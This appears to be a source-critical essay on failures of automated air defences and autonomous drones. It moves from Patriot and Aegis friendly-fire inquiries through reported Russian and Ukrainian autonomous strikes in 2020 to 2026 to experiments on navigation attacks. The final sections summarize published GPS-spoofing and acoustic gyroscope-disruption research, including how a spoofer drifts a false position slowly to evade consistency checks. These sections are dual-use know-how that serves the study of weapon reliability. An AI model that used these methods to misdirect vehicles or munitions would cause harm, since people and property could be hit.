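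During an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips meant to draw missiles away. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. This account comes from a Pentagon report on depleted uranium in the Gulf War and records no injuries.

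The radar on Jarrett's gun received a real echo from the battleship's decoy, and the gun's software took it for a threat. The battleship only had to be near the line of fire to be hit, so the software need not have mistaken the ship itself for a missile. Both ships' defences were reacting to the same attack. The published account is brief and does not reconstruct what Jarrett's crew could see or name any change to the gun, so the case is much weaker evidence than Dhahran.

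### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, an American Patriot missile destroyed it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The official British summary is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

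The radar correctly detected an object descending towards the battery. The software compared the object's flight with the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and found a match. The profile was very broad because it covered many such missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought the profile should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

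The software also took into account that the Tornado did not answer the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado's IFF probably had a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the crew did not know. The battery could send the encrypted signal but did not have the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but it is unclear how much they mattered, since a complete power failure would have disabled both modes.

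MIT Technology Review explains that the Patriot operators' screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons, not a picture of the aircraft, and here the icon meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the crew. They checked for an IFF reply, got none and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which includes the Patriot missile's flight.

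According to the Ministry of Defence, crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in recognizing false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The battery is also described in the summary as operating "autonomously", which here means apart from its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic.

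The board listed eight contributory factors and made 12 recommendations. The commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warning should work in all failure modes. Britain could make those changes itself but had no control over Patriot's target profile, so the board recommended sending its report to the American investigators and having British liaison officers follow up on what they did.

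In early April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after its software misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004). Scharre's later book *Army of None* says that when the false missile track appeared, headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently as a precaution. The system was in automatic-fire mode, so it launched without waiting for approval. The order had allowed the weapon to fire, and the crew seem not to have realized that this was enough to start an attack.

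A Patriot system nearly caused a third loss when it mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which then bombed a radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews described the public summary. The panel thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as writing that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise". The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

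Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft. That period began around the time of the 1991 Scud attacks, so the Army may have focused too heavily on ballistic missiles in response.

The British case raises a doubt about the panel's remedy of giving operators a greater role. The Patriot's operators themselves decided to fire the missile that killed the Tornado's crew. The operators got almost all their information from the system they were supposed to check, and the only test they could make, another IFF query, failed for the same reason as the first. Human approval is a much stronger safeguard when the person has a separate source of information and time to use it.

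### When the data were right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft, helps to identify them and controls the ship's missiles.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation and had the recordings from the ship's computers, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. But operators in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them, and some thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had picked up a military IFF code, probably from a different aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

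Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread good data. The design was partly to blame, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and operators had to work that out from a series of altitude readings. Fogarty recommended studying a way to display this information there.

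A weapon that could attack only descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655 if it had used the recorded data, but not the Tornado, which really was descending. These two cases cannot show whether people or machines make more such errors overall.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The cruiser was coordinating air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman, to which the jets were returning after an attack by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* pointed out that Gettysburg had a far more advanced version of Aegis than Vincennes, along with better sensors and sensor fusion. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

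Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies or failed to match them with radar tracks. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble. These last details come from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

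The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch had just taken over in the control room and did not know that the IFF was faulty. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were therefore labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first one for a Houthi cruise missile. As with the Tornado, a missing reply counted against a friendly aircraft. Unlike a broken transponder, which affects one aircraft, a fault in the ship's own IFF can affect every aircraft around it.

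The first jet's crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later the ship fired at the second jet, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The War Zone reports that there were calls to cease fire, but that people ignored or did not hear them. A stop command that takes minutes to have an effect is too slow to prevent a second launch about a minute after the first.

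The investigators mostly blamed Gettysburg's commanding officer. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*) and criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. According to The Washington Times, "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

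The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and too little cohesion in the group. It mentions neither the IFF fault nor the Link 16 failures. Naval officers told reporters, including one from The War Zone, that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. They also announced 15 training initiatives. The spending on Aegis suggests that the software mattered in the shootdown, as well as the human failures listed in the summary.

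### Shootdowns in 2026

A friendly-fire incident in March 2026 may eventually add to this evidence. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation, according to Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. But Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles. If so, a fighter pilot may have made the mistake, and the case would provide little evidence about automated ground defences. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described the incident as friendly fire, but no official finding on its cause appears to be public.

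The US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that another American fighter is believed to have hit it. If so, the loss was not an air-defence accident.

### From supervised defences to weapons beyond recall

Inquiries are best at reconstructing how one fault led to another. At Dhahran, the GAO inspected the software's instructions and repeated the key calculations, so its explanation does not depend on anyone's memory. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witnesses from both countries. Even so, the investigation took 12 months, partly because American technical data arrived in a format British systems could not use, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. The board identified eight contributing factors but did not estimate how much each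 contributed. It thought a working IFF would have prevented the attack, but a narrower target profile or a crew that waited might also have prevented it.

Accident investigations are a poor basis for estimating failure rates. Patriot's 18% fratricide rate in 2003 alarmed the Army enough that a general asked the U.S. Army Research Laboratory for a separate study of human performance, but the rate came from two losses in only 11 engagements. Treating the engagements as independent trials gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 52%. That range is probably too narrow, because the two losses shared some causes and were not fully independent. Inquiries also begin with an accident, usually one that killed or endangered a government's own people or its allies, so a system that briefly misclassifies an airliner and then corrects itself may leave no public record.

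The causes these inquiries found could easily recur in an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall. A loitering munition can also have too broad a target profile, a clock or position error that grows with time, or a rule that treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. That rule would be much worse against ground targets. Most friendly aircraft in a war carry a transponder, so a missing reply is at least some evidence that an aircraft is hostile, but almost no civilian trucks carry one, so it is hardly any evidence that a truck is military.

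People near an air defence can also repair it. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf crisis and war, and a crew can restart a computer or load missing codes. Nobody can do this for a munition that has lost its link. Inquiries into air defences provide little evidence about environmental change after launch, which UNIDIR lists among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. An interceptor usually flies for a minute or two at most, so civilians have little time to move into a target area, whereas a loitering munition may search for most of an hour.

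A loitering munition can usually hold fire at less risk than an air-defence system can. The Patriot crew in Kuwait thought that waiting might kill them, and at Dhahran an incoming missile that was not intercepted killed 28 people. If a munition searching for trucks lets one go, its owner may lose only the munition. Its designers can therefore require stronger evidence before an attack than an air-defence crew could wait for, although a commander who badly needs those trucks destroyed may not want them to.

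## Battlefield reports from 2020 to 2026

Investigators of the Patriot and Aegis incidents had recordings and surviving crews' accounts. When a one-way drone explodes in a war, usually only wreckage remains, and the enemy who holds it is the one describing it. Reports of autonomous weapons in combat therefore vary widely in strength. A few rest on hardware that outsiders have seen, others on an official's description of hardware, and several on a statement with no supporting evidence.

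### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known early claim comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. Its March 2021 report describes fighting in 2020, when forces of the UN-recognized government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, these systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

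The panel did not establish that a machine had killed people autonomously, although many newspapers took this passage to mean that one had done so for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out the attacks. The sentence about programming describes what the munition could do without a link, not what one of them did. The panel gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous attack, and never said outright that a Kargu-2 acting alone had killed anyone. It was looking for breaches of the embargo, so it needed to show that the weapon had reached Libya, not how the weapon chose its targets.

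The manufacturer, STM, denied the claim. Its chief executive told Nikkei Asia in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had an interest in denying it and had advertised the drone's onboard image processing and machine learning. Neither account can be checked without a recovered flight computer.

### Satellite guidance under interference

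Ukraine provides better evidence of how interference affects a weapon's position estimate. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers towards a set of coordinates using GPS and inertial navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2024 that Excalibur at first hit about 70% of its targets in Ukraine, but only 6% six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its electronic warfare. That drop raises the average number of shells needed per hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

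Isabelle Khurshudyan and Alex Horton of The Washington Post reported something similar in *Russian jamming leaves some high-tech U.S. weapons ineffective in Ukraine* (2024), citing confidential Ukrainian assessments that put Excalibur's hit rate below 10%. They also wrote that Ukraine had stopped using the shell. Both figures may come from the same Ukrainian data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A hit rate also doesn't show where the other shells landed, or how many missed for reasons other than jamming, such as outdated coordinates.

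Excalibur does not choose its target, so a shell with a wrong position estimate hits whatever is at the wrong spot, often an empty field. The munition over the haulage yard had the same kind of error but aimed accurately at a lorry, which is probably worse in populated areas.

Interference also brings down drones. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in *Meatgrinder* (2023) that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. They considered Russian electronic warfare a major cause.

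### Cameras instead of radio

An ordinary attack drone needs satellite signals to find its position and a radio link to send video to its operator and receive commands. Each army in Ukraine jams both. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the jamming is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Both sides also adopted what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which an operator picks a target on the video and software holds the lock for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. In tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly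 armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without help from the pilot. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a target-lock module from $150 and claims that it raises hit rates two to five times. The ministry and the firm are both describing their own products, and neither figure includes how often the lock moved to the wrong object.

Last-mile autonomy leaves only seconds for the scene to change before impact. A drone that also finds its own target can fly the whole way without a control link. The enemy then has no link to jam and no transmission to trace to the operator, but the operator cannot see the target.

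Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined recovered examples of Russia's V2U drone and published its findings in June 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the V2U's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets by itself. The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small robotics module that can run a recognition network on board. It has only one GPS module, which the agency took as a sign that Ukrainian jamming was pushing Russia away from satellite navigation.

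The V2U instead compares its live camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone*. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* adds that the drone carries lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A radio jammer cannot affect a camera, but the stored photographs can go out of date when snow covers fields or shelling destroys buildings. There appear to be no public figures on how often a V2U gets lost.

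The V2U's hardware suggests that it can act autonomously, but it is much harder to show that a particular drone did so in an attack. Early examples had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, through which an operator could take manual control, so a person may have chosen the target in any attack by these drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as "Flash", later reported at least three V2Us without a modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. If these three had no other link, nobody could have steered them after launch.

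Beskrestnov also said that a drone had attacked a crowd in a market. He named no town or date and described no wreckage. If the attack took place, the software might have mistaken the stalls for vehicles, or someone might have sent the drone to kill shoppers.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The most detailed case so far involves the Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced Russian fixed-wing drone. Ukrainian officials say that Russia began testing autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, in May 2026. On 3 July, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) relayed a warning from Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the defence minister, that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas there in large numbers.

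Three days later, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the city from the morning on, UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) reported. About six Molniyas flew towards one station, 14 kilometres from the front line, without transmitting. Their operators had sent them there without designating an aim point and had no radio link to designate one later. On the approach, the software in one drone selected a target, most likely propane tanks. Before reaching it, the drone struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. Accounting student Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

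This account comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which Hindustan Times and others summarized. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons for thinking that the drones were autonomous. Each reason supports a different part of the claim:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
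|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, no radio emissions | Nobody steered the drone during the attack | It may have flown to coordinates set before launch |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin | The drone could run a recognition network | The computer may have handled only navigation |
| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by camera | How it chose a target |
| Code with classes of object to attack | The software could pick a target on arrival | What it detected on this flight |

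The code is the most important finding because, as *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone without antennas could simply have been following a programmed route. The investigators could read the code because the module was unencrypted. They said it showed that the developers had trained the system to recognize and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects. If he is right, the training images may have been partly or wholly synthetic, which would make distribution shift more likely.

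It is less clear which drone the module came from. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two Molniyas that, according to Rzeczpospolita, had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and the reporters photographed a Jetson Orin in each. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the modules were its own. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes readable modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. The evidence that the fatal drone carried a Jetson Orin therefore depends partly on the assumption that it was built like the others. That assumption is reasonable for a mass-produced aircraft, but Russia may have been using more than one version. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru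 detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports a different onboard computer, the FlyCore FC-202, in another recovered Molniya.

The accounts also changed after the attack. That day, the head of the regional administration said that the drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars, killing two people and injuring nine, according to prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. Death tolls often rise as injured people die in hospital. The change in the reported point of impact, from the station's grounds to the wall of an apartment building, matters more because the usual explanation of the deaths depends on where the drone hit.

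Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. Rzeczpospolita reported that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. Software probably chose the final target, but the evidence does not prove it.

Whether that makes the Molniya an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only decided which part to hit. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it from a category it had been trained to recognise. The second description seems to fit the ICRC's definition well, since the user did not know which object the drone would attack. A government that wanted to keep such drones legal would probably say the target was the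 petrol station.

### What killed the three people

The choice of target did not directly cause the deaths. As far as anyone has reported, the software was searching for propane tanks at a petrol station that had them, and it may have recognized them correctly. The drone then failed to clear a building on its way, which The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes as a failure to manoeuvre around it.

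No published account explains that failure. It may have been a misperception, if the stored terrain images had no building heights and the environment model therefore showed a clear path where there was a wall. Or the software may have detected the wall too late for a fixed-wing aircraft to turn, or a gust may have pushed the drone off its path. A drone flying to preset coordinates or one with a human pilot could have hit the same wall, although a pilot with working video might have seen the building and the people beside it.

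A better recognition model would not have saved the victims. Better obstacle avoidance might have saved them, but the drone would then have reached the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people. Operators put civilians at risk by sending the drone to a city petrol station in daytime, whatever its software then did. The strike is good evidence that Russia used onboard target selection among civilians, but poor evidence of how often such software picks the wrong object.

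Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since tried to confuse the recognition software. According to Tom's Hardware, they have put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks. The sheets break up the outline that the model has learned to recognize. Russia seems to have used the same idea when it laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have trouble recognizing an aircraft with tyres on its wings, The War Zone reported.

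No test of the sheeting appears to be public. It might make the drone fail to recognise the tanks, but with no link to an operator the drone would fly on and come down elsewhere, perhaps on the next object that matches a trained category. Russia could also photograph the covered tanks and retrain the model. The sheets are cheap, though, and people can put them up without knowing exactly how the software works. Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that these Molniyas have no control channel or satellite navigation to interfere with. If he is right, electronic warfare is not an alternative to the sheeting.

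### Claims with less behind them

Ukraine may have carried out an earlier lethal attack with autonomous drones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said that ten autonomous quadcopters had killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years before. In this one-off test, the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The manufacturer is the main source and has a commercial interest in the claim. If its description is accurate, the target profile included anyone who entered the area, even civilians and Ukrainian soldiers, so the software could hardly have misclassified anything.

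In March 2026, debris of a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, turned up near Independence Monument in central Kyiv, much farther from the front than a Lancet normally flies. The trade publication Defense Express concluded from a preliminary analysis that the drone could navigate and search for targets autonomously. Beskrestnov suggested that a larger drone might have dropped the debris there as part of an information operation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian AI-controlled Lancet drone reportedly reaches Kyiv's city center*. The debris would be the same in either case, so specialists turned to radio signals, radar data and video from interceptor drones to find out how it had got there.

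### Drones off course, decoys and friendly drones

Interference can also send a long-range drone into a country that is not at war. In August 2025 the remains of one turned up in a field in southern Estonia. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service said it was probably a Ukrainian drone meant for a target in Russia, and that Russian GPS interference had probably diverted it. Estonia had no obvious motive to invent this, and heavy interference with satellite signals in the region is well known. The drone's position log, if it survived, could test the explanation. Successful spoofing should leave a calculated track that differs from the drone's real path, whereas a programming mistake would leave a correct record of a flight to the wrong place.

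Interference is also an easy excuse for a deliberate incursion. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland on 10 September 2025, a general from Belarus, Russia's ally, said that electronic warfare had thrown drones off course. Polish ministers called the incursion deliberate. Jamming alone seems unlikely to have sent so many drones in one direction.

Several of the drones in Poland were Gerberas, which Russia builds from cheap materials such as foam and plywood and often sends without a warhead. A Gerbera can look like a more dangerous attack drone on radar, so defenders may spend expensive missiles on it. Ukraine has used decoys on the ground. In 2022 John Hudson of The Washington Post reported, in *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system*, that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The number came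 from Ukrainian officials, who had a strong incentive to publicize a success. Russian drone operators had seen the copies on video and passed on their coordinates, so the decoys fooled people rather than target-recognition software. These cases don't show that decoys also fool machine-learning models, though they may well do so.

Soldiers also destroy their own side's drones, because they often cannot tell whose drone is approaching. A manager at the drone maker Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which drew on interviews by Business Insider. Nobody knows how many drones Ukraine loses this way. Some soldiers carry scissors to cut any fibre-optic cable they find, whichever side it belongs to. Units try to reduce the losses by telling neighbouring units when and where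 they will fly, and Ukraine's Delta battle-management system has a layer for tracking friendly drones.

Software that attacked drones by their appearance would have trouble telling friendly drones from enemy ones, since Russia and Ukraine fly many similar models. Ukraine's interceptors still rely on a person to choose the target. NV reports that an operator selects it on a screen, and the interceptor then homes in on it by itself.

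### Few logs and interested witnesses

Almost everything public about Russia's autonomous drones comes from Ukraine, and much of it from Beskrestnov. Levytska, NV, Mezha and *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* all relay his claims. He sees a lot of wreckage and is willing to doubt a dramatic story, as he did with the Lancet in Kyiv. But he advises a government at war that benefits when its allies worry about Russian weapons and when Nvidia comes under pressure over its modules. The reports of the Zaporizhzhia strike also share a source. Meduza, Tom's Hardware and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) agree on the main points because they all summarize the same New York Times article.

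The wreckage is a biased sample. Investigators learn most from drones that failed to explode, because an exploding warhead can destroy the drone's computer. They also do not know how many drones took off or how many wrong attacks went unnoticed, so a failure rate is even harder to estimate than it was for Patriot.

Investigators who can read a drone's code can learn what the software was built to do, but not what it registered in the last seconds of a flight. To reconstruct a misperception, they would need timestamped records of the camera images, the scores for each candidate object and the position estimate. A drone without a transmitter cannot send these data back, and its makers have little reason to store them on board because they expect the aircraft to explode.

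Errors from environmental change are the hardest to find. If a V2U drone without a modem destroys a grain lorry, its operator may never find out. A Ukrainian investigator who finds the burnt lorry and some drone parts cannot tell whether the software mistook the lorry for a military truck, whether the operator meant to attack civilian traffic, or whether an army convoy had been there when the drone took off.

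## Experiments on false navigation and sensor signals

A researcher who spoofs a drone on a test range knows both where the drone is and where its software calculates it to be, while investigators of wreckage in Ukraine rarely know either position. Experiments can therefore show how a false signal causes a misperception, and they show that this can happen before any classifier is run to find a target. In many experiments, the sensor works as designed and accurately measures a faked signal.

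### How a false position becomes a false course

A GNSS receiver calculates its position from how long satellite signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent the signal. With four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so small changes in the relative arrival times can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

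*Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, by Bhatti and Humphreys, explains that civilian GPS signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and their content is predictable. Nothing in the signals they studied proves that a satellite sent them. Real signals are also very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. A careful spoofer first transmits signals that match the real ones, then makes them diverge slowly. Slow divergence also lets a false position pass a Kalman filter's consistency gate.

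A University of Texas team tested false navigation signals on a drone at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, about 1.5 metres long and similar to the drones that police forces used. It was hovering about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the spoofer. Its receiver switched to the false signals at once. The spoofer then simulated a movement, and the autopilot flew the opposite way to cancel it. If the false position drifts 10 metres east, the drone flies 10 metres west, and its software then calculates that it is back at the hover point.

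The team controlled the drone in all three dimensions, but only for short periods and with a safety pilot standing by. To steer it precisely, the spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres and anticipate the autopilot's reactions. Making the drone crash was much easier. An enemy would need precise control to capture a munition intact, but an unintended engagement only requires the munition's position estimate to be wrong while something that fits the target profile is nearby.

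In June 2013 Bhatti and Humphreys took a spoofer aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the captain's cooperation. They transmitted from the deck towards the ship's own antennas, so the test provides no evidence about range. The false signals made the yacht appear to drift sideways, as if in a current. The captain steered to bring the displayed position back to the planned course, which took the yacht itself off that course.

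The false drift was at first 0.5 metres per second, or about one knot, which is a believable current. It took the yacht past the edge of a 200-metre safety corridor in about seven minutes. The team then raised the drift to 2 metres per second until the yacht was 700 metres off its route. According to Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops*, the captain said that those on the bridge were "absolutely unaware of any difference" and that no alarm went off.

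Bhatti and Humphreys had also designed a detector that compared GPS with dead reckoning, an estimate of position from compass and speed alone. They later ran it on the recorded data with one check every 250 seconds, repeating the analysis with five different starting times. The detector caught the fast drift before the ship left the corridor in four of the five cases, but never caught the slow drift in time. The ship's speed sensor was broken, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed, but they doubted that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors could reliably catch such a slow attack in time.

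In their calculations, the less error a ship can tolerate, the more likely an attack is to exceed that limit undetected. If the detector is allowed one false alarm a month, the worst-case attack takes a ship 3 kilometres off course undetected about 67% of the time. For limits of 400 metres or less, the chance is above 90%, and it approaches zero only at about 7 kilometres. These percentages do not apply to a munition, which flies for a much shorter time and measures its own acceleration. But the munition in the truck-park example had only 250 metres between the centre of its permitted square and the edge, so it could tolerate much less error than a ship in open water.

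When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote, there were no confirmed reports of malicious GNSS spoofing. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a recent surge in such attacks on aircraft. Some receivers have also improved. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) concluded that the drone maker DJI had fixed a weakness that papers up to 2020 exploited. That study used a simpler attack, with false signals that were not synchronized with the real ones, so it is weak evidence about the Texas method.

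### What encryption leaves open

Armed forces can use encrypted GPS signals. A spoofer without the key cannot predict the code and so cannot forge it in advance, which is why Bhatti and Humphreys consider military signals resistant to spoofing.

Encryption does not stop jamming, since noise can drown out a signal whether or not the jammer can read it. The effect of jamming then depends on how the receiver reacts. In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had jammed its control links and fed it false coordinates, so that it landed in Iran as if it were near its base in Afghanistan. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted signals. But they add that some experts had suggested an attacker could jam the military signals and spoof the civilian ones, if the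 drone's software switched to civilian signals whenever it lost the military ones.

Nobody has shown publicly that this happened, but designers of any weapon with a military receiver must decide whether the receiver may switch to civilian signals under jamming. Allowing the switch brings back the weakness that encryption removed, while forbidding it means the weapon has to rely on its other sensors.

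An attacker can also rebroadcast encrypted signals without decoding them. The survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) lists receiving and reproducing satellite signals as a simple form of spoofing that needs only low-cost hardware, though it is referring to public signals. A simple relay delays all the signals equally. The receiver treats this shared delay as an error in its own clock, so it calculates the position of the antenna that captured the signals instead of its own. The attacker therefore has much less choice of false position than with forged civilian signals. A receiver with a good clock might also detect that the copies arrive later than the originals. There seems to be no public information on how well particular military receivers resist rebroadcast.

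### Sound against gyroscopes

Inertial navigation is the usual fallback when satellite signals fail. It has no radio receiver, so false radio signals can't mislead it, but physical forces can still disturb its sensors. The small gyroscopes in most drones contain a tiny mass that vibrates constantly. When the drone turns, the mass moves sideways, and the electronics convert that movement into a rate of rotation. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can also shake it, making the gyroscope register rotation when there is none.

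Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope for *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015) and found that sound disturbed seven. In the worst case, the spread of the readings grew 31-fold. They found no effect on the other eight but could not rule one out, because some of the manufacturers' data sheets listed resonances that the tests had missed.

The researchers then built two drones, each with one of the affected gyroscopes. The first fell out of the air in all 20 trials. Its flight software used the raw readings without checking them, so the commands to the rotors jumped between their minimum and maximum. The second drone flew normally because sound disturbed only its measurement of turning left and right, which a magnetometer, acting as a compass, also measured.

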